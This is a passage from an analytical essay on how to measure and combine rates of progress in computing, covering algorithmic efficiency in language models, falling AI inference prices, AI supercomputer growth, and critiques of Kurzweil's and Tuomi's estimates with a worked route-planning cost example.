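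The usual calculation multiplies hardware gains by algorithmic gains as if the algorithmic gain were the same for everyone. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models, removing modern ingredients one at a time, and measuring how much more computation the model needed to reach the same result. Most ingredients reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older type of network, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Measured in doublings, the gain was a third smaller than predicted because the improvements overlapped. This is direct evidence against Kurzweil's assumption that each innovation contributes an independent multiple.

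They then compared LSTMs and transformers at different sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, while a transformer, introduced in 2017 and used in current chatbots, can look back at all the earlier text at once. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the trend to the amount of computation used for notable models in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

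For the larger runs of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch to early transformers supplies 352-fold of this. Another 3.7-fold comes from a better rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text, and this gain too is small at small scale. Everything else adds only 2.6-fold. The doubling time of algorithmic efficiency therefore depends on how much computation a developer can afford:

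| Training run | Algorithmic gain | Doubling time | With hardware that doubles every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 10^16 operations (Gundlach) | about 20-fold in ten years | 28 months | 13 months |
| Large run of 2023 (Gundlach, extrapolated) | 3,360-fold, 2012–2023 | 11 months | 8 months |
| Published language models (Ho) | 22,000-fold, 2012–2023 | 8 months | 6 months |

A university group training small models would have seen algorithms improve more slowly than hardware, and the two together would have given it a doubling time of about 13 months.

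This finding changes how hardware and software gains multiply. If a new method's advantage grows in proportion to C^g, where C is the computation used for training, then effective computation is C × C^g = C^(1+g), and each doubling of hardware brings 1 + g doublings of effective computation. In one illustration, Gundlach and colleagues find that the advantage over LSTMs grows 63 percent a year while the computation used for notable models grows 4.1-fold, which makes g about 0.35. A developer with a fixed budget, whose chips double in price-performance every 24 months, would then see effective computation double about every 18 months without any new methods. Measured against an ordinary transformer instead of an LSTM, the same models have a constant twofold advantage, so g is zero and the doubling time is 24 months.

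An algorithmic rate means little unless the study names the method it uses for comparison. It is also wrong to multiply an algorithmic rate from the largest training runs by the hardware gain that a buyer gets for a fixed sum, because the budgets for those runs grew quickly and part of the algorithmic rate came from the extra spending.

Economists who model AI progress have begun to consider how gains from better algorithms depend on computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the standard formula, in which capability equals algorithms times computation, as misspecified. It considers an alternative in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computation to exploit them. But it also suggests that researchers may have developed methods that suit large scale because they expected computation to keep growing, and that they might find more small-scale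 gains once it stops. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that gains might not reach everyone, because leading companies can keep their methods secret.

The evidence for scale dependence is limited because the networks in the experiments had at most 29 million weights, and the 2023 figures extend their trends across several powers of ten. If the estimated difference between the trends were a quarter larger or smaller, the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain, but the exact multiples could shift a lot. Few researchers have studied how best to train large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. The 3,360-fold estimate is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho's 22,000-fold estimate. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better training data and other changes they did not test could explain the difference.

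### The price of a fixed result

The price a user pays for a given result reflects improvements at every level. Companies sell access to language models by the token, usually quoting a price per million. Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a given benchmark score, such as the one GPT-4 achieved at its release. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and answered 33 percent of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly. In December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 cost $0.12 and answered 53 percent. The price fell 312-fold in 21 months, halving every two and a half months.

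Epoch AI's fitted trend for this score is a 40-fold fall each year. Across six benchmarks and many scores, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, or halving times from 4 months to 5 weeks. The fastest falls came in the most recent year of the data, and Epoch AI is not sure they will last.

The cost of an answer depends on the number of tokens as well as the price per token, and newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they reply. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. Among the cheapest models at each level of performance, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions and 11.7-fold a year on a mathematics test from April 2024 to November 2025. It fell 4.7-fold a year on a software engineering test, but with so few models that the data are also consistent with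 no fall.

Prices fell at very different rates for different levels of performance. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold, halving every 16 months. The price of a newly achieved level seems to fall very fast at first and then more slowly, so an average over many levels depends heavily on how many new ones it includes.

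### Falling costs and falling profit margins

A price can fall because a company spends less on each answer or because it accepts less profit. Lower margins can make prices fall quickly, but only for a while. If 80 percent of a price is profit, the company can cut the price at most fivefold without losing money.

Gundlach and colleagues separate the two by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can offer the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of the hardware it occupies. They attribute any faster fall in the prices of all models to shrinking margins, and then divide the open-weight trend by the yearly improvement in chip prices. What remains is their estimate of algorithmic progress:

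| Yearly fall in price, by cause | Science questions | Halving time | Mathematics test | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller margins | 1.2-fold | 58 months | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 23 months | 1.4-fold | 23 months |
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 7 months | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| All three | 5.3-fold | 5 months | 11.7-fold | 3 months |

Without the change in margins, the cost of reaching a fixed score halves about every five and a half months on both tests. This is still more than twice as fast as Kurzweil's rate, and most of the decline comes from software.

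The split is approximate. "Algorithms" here means everything except margins and hardware prices, including better training data and distillation. Distillation partly shifts computation from answering to training. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a tenfold reduction in computation per answer takes 10 to 100 times as much training computation. The estimates also depend on which models count. Among all the open-weight models that Gundlach and colleagues tested on the science questions, rather than only those offering the best value, prices at a fixed score fell 1.2-fold a year, which is less than the gain from hardware alone.

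### Prices across the whole market

These studies follow the cheapest model that is good enough, much as Kurzweil follows the best machine at each date. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, instead applies economists' hedonic method to the whole market for text and code models. He estimated each model's capability from 64 benchmarks and used more than 21,000 posted prices to work out how the price of a given capability changed between January 2025 and July 2026.

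| Estimate | Period | Yearly fall | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, price per token at a fixed score | 2023–2025 | 9- to 900-fold | 1 to 4 months |
| Gundlach, cost of a fixed score | 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold | 4 to 5 months |
| Zhu, price per token at a given capability | 2025–2026 | 40% | 16 months |
| Zhu, price per token of the same model | 2025–2026 | 7% | about 10 years |

The last row is a matched-model index, so it misses progress that reaches buyers through new models that cost about as much as the ones they surpass. Such indexes have the same problem with chips whose list prices stay fixed.

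Zhu's main estimate implies slower progress than a 12-month halving, but his other estimates range from 34 to 89 log points a year, or halving times of 24 to 9 months. The estimates depend on how he corrects for errors in measuring capability and on whether he leaves out six benchmarks that models may have seen in training. Leaving them out barely changes the ranking of the models, but it changes the estimated distances between them, which the index depends on.

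Zhu's method explains only part of the gap between his result and those of the other studies. When he followed the lowest price among models above a fixed level of capability, as the threshold studies do, the price still halved only every 10 to 18 months, depending on the level. The period seems to matter too. According to its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI's analysis covers April 2023 to March 2025, when the market was new. Half of the fall in Zhu's index happened in two months of 2025, when cheap new models arrived, and the index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

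For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu found that prices at a given capability halved about every 4 months when he counted all models equally and every 3 months when he weighted them by tokens bought. This small sample from one marketplace suggests that the official-style index understates what active buyers gained. All of these are list prices, so with private discounts, actual prices may have fallen faster or slower.

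### The cost of a completed task

An earlier version of Zhu's paper also reported a result for the price per completed task, but he has withdrawn it. He had only one count of the tokens each model used, made in July or August 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. One of his three series for tasks falls and two rise, but all three are consistent with no change. The data therefore don't show whether the price of a task fell more slowly than the price of a token.

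Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that AI was becoming 13 times cheaper each year, with its cost halving about every three months. According to Zhu, the underlying study by Emberson and Roodman tracks the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance since 2023, allowing for different models, reasoning lengths and token limits. Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest at some level in that study, so they cannot confirm or refute its result.

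Users who want the best result face rising costs. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the leading model on their benchmarks became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score needs a hundred times as much computation, the best score costs ten times as much as before. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on a set of visual puzzles. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that such costs may not last, since the price of reaching any given level of performance soon falls.

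## Choosing which total to use

The cost of getting a given score from a language model halved about every five months in 2024 and 2025, while the cost of running a single ordinary task on a server processor hardly fell between 2015 and 2022. Each figure combines several levels of innovation, but not the same ones, so a forecaster has to decide what the total will be used for before adding up rates.

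### Four questions and the levels that belong in each

| Question | What belongs in the answer | What would be an error | Recent doubling or halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| How dense will the next chip be? | Manufacturing | Adding chip size, clock speed or design | 36 months or more |
| What will today's program cost to run in five years? | Manufacturing, processor design, the rest of the machine, better compilers | Adding new algorithms, or number formats the program can't use | 71 months with every core busy, 150 months or more for one task |
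| What will today's result cost by any method? | Every level, including algorithms | Adding hardware gains to a price that already reflects them | About 5 months for language models, 24 months for planning problems |
| How much computing will the world have? | Hardware price-performance and growth in spending | Treating the answer as a rate of innovation | About 9 months for newly sold AI chips |

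Transistor counts rise partly because chips get larger, so using them to predict the density of the next chip is a common mistake. A count that doubles every 25 months grows 5.3-fold in five years, while density that doubles every 36 months grows only 3.2-fold.

Someone who will still be running the same program in five years gains from a new processor only as far as it speeds up that program. A better compiler also helps if they recompile the program, but a better algorithm doesn't count because it would make a different program. Shorter number formats don't help if the program needs 64-bit numbers.

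If only the result matters, the total should include improvements in algorithms. No single rate then applies to all problems, because algorithms improve much faster for some than for others.

The world's supply of computing depends on how many chips people buy as well as how good the chips are. Forecasts also differ depending on whether they count the stock in use or new additions. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, while the amount newly installed was 2.7 times that of 2024. It also estimates that new additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year and no chips are retired, the stock would grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and a little more slowly each year after that, reaching 108 times its present size in five years. If the stock instead kept tripling every year, it would reach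 243 times its present size.

### Tests for a meaningful total

A total needs a fixed unit of work, because the gain from a better machine depends on whether the task grows with it. A program that can divide 95 percent of its work among cores finishes the same job about 17 times as fast on 128 cores as on one. If the user instead enlarges the divisible part until it keeps all 128 cores busy, the machine does about 122 times as much work as one core would in the same time. This second way of counting, proposed by the computer scientist John Gustafson, suits a company that searches more web pages every year, but not someone who wants the same job finished sooner.

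Fixed tasks also go out of date. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, static benchmarks for AI systems quickly become obsolete, and companies often submit software written specially for the test. Similarly, Tuomi reports that SPEC revised its processor tests in 1992 partly because manufacturers had learned to write compilers tuned to the test programs. A benchmark's publisher can reduce this problem by running the old and new tests on the same machines at each change and linking the two series.

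The total has to include all the costs. SemiAnalysis's benchmark reports total cost of ownership (the price of the hardware plus the cost of running it) in dollars per million tokens, according to Tom's Hardware. This unit still doesn't account for speed, and a chip that serves many users at once produces cheaper tokens but delivers them to each user more slowly.

Some omitted costs matter more than others. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, had $7 billion of hardware and needed about 300 megawatts of power. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, four years of electricity would add about $840 million, or 12 percent. Performance per watt on such machines grew 1.34-fold a year, about as fast as performance per dollar of hardware, so leaving out electricity hardly changes the doubling time. Leaving out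 main memory, whose price has recently halved only every 51 to 65 months, or programmers' time, which doesn't get cheaper at all, would change it more.

The rule for picking machines has to be the same at each date. Pilz and colleagues fitted a trend to 57 machines that were among the ten fastest AI supercomputers when they started up, and found that performance doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025. But Colossus was only a little over 50 times as fast as Summit, the Oak Ridge National Laboratory machine that led in 2019, which works out to one doubling every 13 months. Summit was well above the later trend, so starting from it gives a slower rate. The four-month difference comes entirely from defining "the leading machine" in two reasonable ways.

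A forecast should count the improvement at each level only once. Suppose a forecaster starts with the cost of a language model's answers, which halves every five months and already reflects cheaper chips, and then also applies the halving of AI chip prices every 23 months. The combined halving time is about four months, which makes the forecast cost about six times too low after five years.

Potential computing capacity has to be kept separate from the computing actually done. Pilz and colleagues add up the chips' advertised maximum speeds, which no real program reaches. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a newer index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents has recently grown much faster than the peak speed of its chips.

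### Growth in spending and Kurzweil's 10.4 months

The last test is to keep growth in spending apart from innovation. Kurzweil gives a doubling time of 10.4 months for all the transistor cycles in the world, which seems to support his claim with something to spare. But that supply also grows when people buy more chips, and buying a second chip at the same price is not innovation. The combination rule separates the two:

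1/T(all cycles) = 1/T(cycles per dollar) + 1/T(spending)

In Kurzweil's worked example, the cost of a transistor cycle halved about every 13 months. If both figures cover roughly the same years, spending on chips must have doubled about every 52 months, or grown 17 percent a year, and so accounted for a fifth of the doublings.

Some of that spending growth was inflation. Adjusting for it shortens the halving time for the cost of a cycle to about 12 months and lengthens the doubling time of spending to about six years. The 10.4-month doubling time stays the same because it describes the number of cycles, not money. So Kurzweil's claim of 12 months roughly holds for transistor cycles per inflation-adjusted dollar up to 2002, but the 10.4-month figure is not additional evidence for it.

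Spending has mattered far more in AI. The 2.5-fold yearly growth that Pilz and colleagues found comes equally from using 1.6 times as many chips each year and from chips becoming 1.6 times as fast. Innovation doesn't account for all of the gain in speed, because faster chips also cost more. Hardware cost, adjusted for inflation, grew 1.9-fold a year, so performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, doubling every 30 months. Spending therefore supplied about 0.9 of the 1.3 doublings a year.

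The same split appears at individual companies. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. Each watt delivered about a third more computing than the year before, which accounts for a fifth of the doublings in OpenAI's computing power. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI. Their combined computing power doubled, so the average chip was only about 21 percent more powerful.

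The choice of total affects how far ahead the trend can be extended. Pilz and colleagues calculate that on current trends the leading machine of June 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They think finding the power will be the main obstacle. If spending on the largest machine stopped growing and performance per dollar kept improving at the same pace, the doubling time for its speed would lengthen from 9 months to 30.

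### One program, three forecasts

Suppose a delivery company pays $100,000 a year to rent server processors, and keeps every core busy with a program that plans its routes. These are mixed-integer problems. The company wants to know what planning the same routes will cost in five years. If rents follow the cost of computing on the chips, three totals give these answers:

| Total | Halving time | Fall in cost over five years | Yearly bill in five years |
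|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's rate for price-performance | 12 months | 32-fold | $3,100 |
| The same program on new processors | 71 months | 1.8-fold | $56,000 |
| The same routes, with whatever solver is then best | 27 months | 4.7-fold | $21,000 |

The $56,000 forecast uses the rate that Coyle and Hampton measured for server processors between 2015 and 2022. The $21,000 forecast adds the 43-month doubling time that Koch and colleagues found for mixed-integer solvers from 2001 to 2020. The highest bill is 18 times the lowest, although all three forecasts cover the same routes and start from $100,000.

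The $3,100 forecast is hard to defend for this company. It would require a new kind of chip that suits route planning, or much faster progress in solvers. The choice between the other two depends on whether the company will replace its solver. Replacing it might cost a one-time $30,000 in programmers' time, and would save about $35,000 a year by the fifth year.

Both remaining forecasts are uncertain. If the program could use only one core, its cost would halve every 150 months at best, and the bill would still be about $76,000. Solvers could also improve much faster than Koch and colleagues found. At the 13-month doubling time that Bixby measured for 1991 to 2012, the bill would fall to about $2,300, less than at Kurzweil's rate. A 10.4-month doubling time would give a bill of about $1,800, but that treats other buyers' extra spending as a saving for this one.

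Adding the remaining costs brings the forecasts much closer together. If the company also pays someone a constant $40,000 a year to maintain the program, the three totals become $43,000, $96,000 and $61,000. The highest is then a little over twice the lowest.

### What each position gets right

Kurzweil uses the price-performance of the best machine available at each date. This is the right rule for finding when something first becomes affordable, and for buyers who can switch to new hardware and rewrite their software. AI developers did both when they moved to graphics processors, and an average over all computers would have hidden their gain. The rule is also consistent, because it always picks the record holder. But Kurzweil cannot apply the result to everyone, because the record-setting machines may not suit a program like the delivery company's.

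Tuomi argues that computing power can be defined only by the tasks people use a computer for. The evidence supports him, because measured rates of improvement differ greatly from one task to another. But he goes too far when he concludes that there is no well-defined criterion or data for arguing that computing power grew exponentially, because we can measure the cost of doing a specific task.

Tuomi also weakens his own case for slow progress by citing Pakes's observation that hedonic price indexes miss the gain from products that open up new uses.

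Denning and Lewis find a separate doubling mechanism at each of three levels. On chips, engineers shrink the components. In whole systems, they remove bottlenecks and divide large data sets among many processors. Among users, each person who adopts a technology persuades others at a rate a. If n people have adopted it, the number grows by a × n per unit of time, which is exponential growth with a doubling time of ln 2 / a. Growth slows once about half of the possible users have adopted it.

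They argue that all three must grow exponentially, or the slowest will hold back the others. One reason is that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so the market has to grow to pay for it. Kurzweil's figures imply that chip spending doubles every 52 months, which is close to that pace, though the match may be a coincidence.

This explains well why improvement compounds at many levels, and it supports Kurzweil against the idea that Moore's law is only a self-fulfilling forecast. But it doesn't give a combined rate, and the three levels don't belong in one total. Growth in the number of users adds to the world's supply of computing. It lowers the cost of a given program only indirectly, by paying for better factories.

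Denning and Lewis also misread the speed of Kurzweil's century-long trend. They describe it as growth of 14 powers of ten in 100 years, or a doubling about every 1.3 years. But 14 powers of ten are 46.5 doublings, or one every 26 months, which is close to the 25-month average of Kurzweil's fitted curve.

### Capacity and usefulness

Even the right total measures only capacity. Kurzweil concedes that exponential gains in capacity often bring only linear gains in usefulness, as in chess. A player usually has about 35 possible moves, so a program that looks one turn further ahead has to consider about 35 times as many positions. Good search methods let it skip most of them, which cuts the factor to about six, or 2.6 doublings. A program can therefore look one turn further ahead every 2.6 years if capacity doubles every 12 months, and every 7.8 years if it doubles every 36 months.

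Over forty years, a 12-month doubling time gives 100 million times as much computing capacity as a 36-month one. In chess, that lets a program look about ten turns further ahead, five for each player. For tasks like this, the dispute between Kurzweil and Tuomi is about whether progress is three times as fast, a difference that is still important but much smaller than the gap in capacity.

Tuomi reports a related explanation for falling prices from the economist Robert Gordon. Each improvement may be worth less to buyers than the one before, so manufacturers have to keep offering far more computing for less money to persuade people to buy again. On this view, a short halving time is partly a sign that extra computing has lost value.

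A computer can also become more useful while its capacity stays the same. Tuomi's example is connecting a computer to the Internet, which immediately makes it far more valuable but doesn't make its processor faster.
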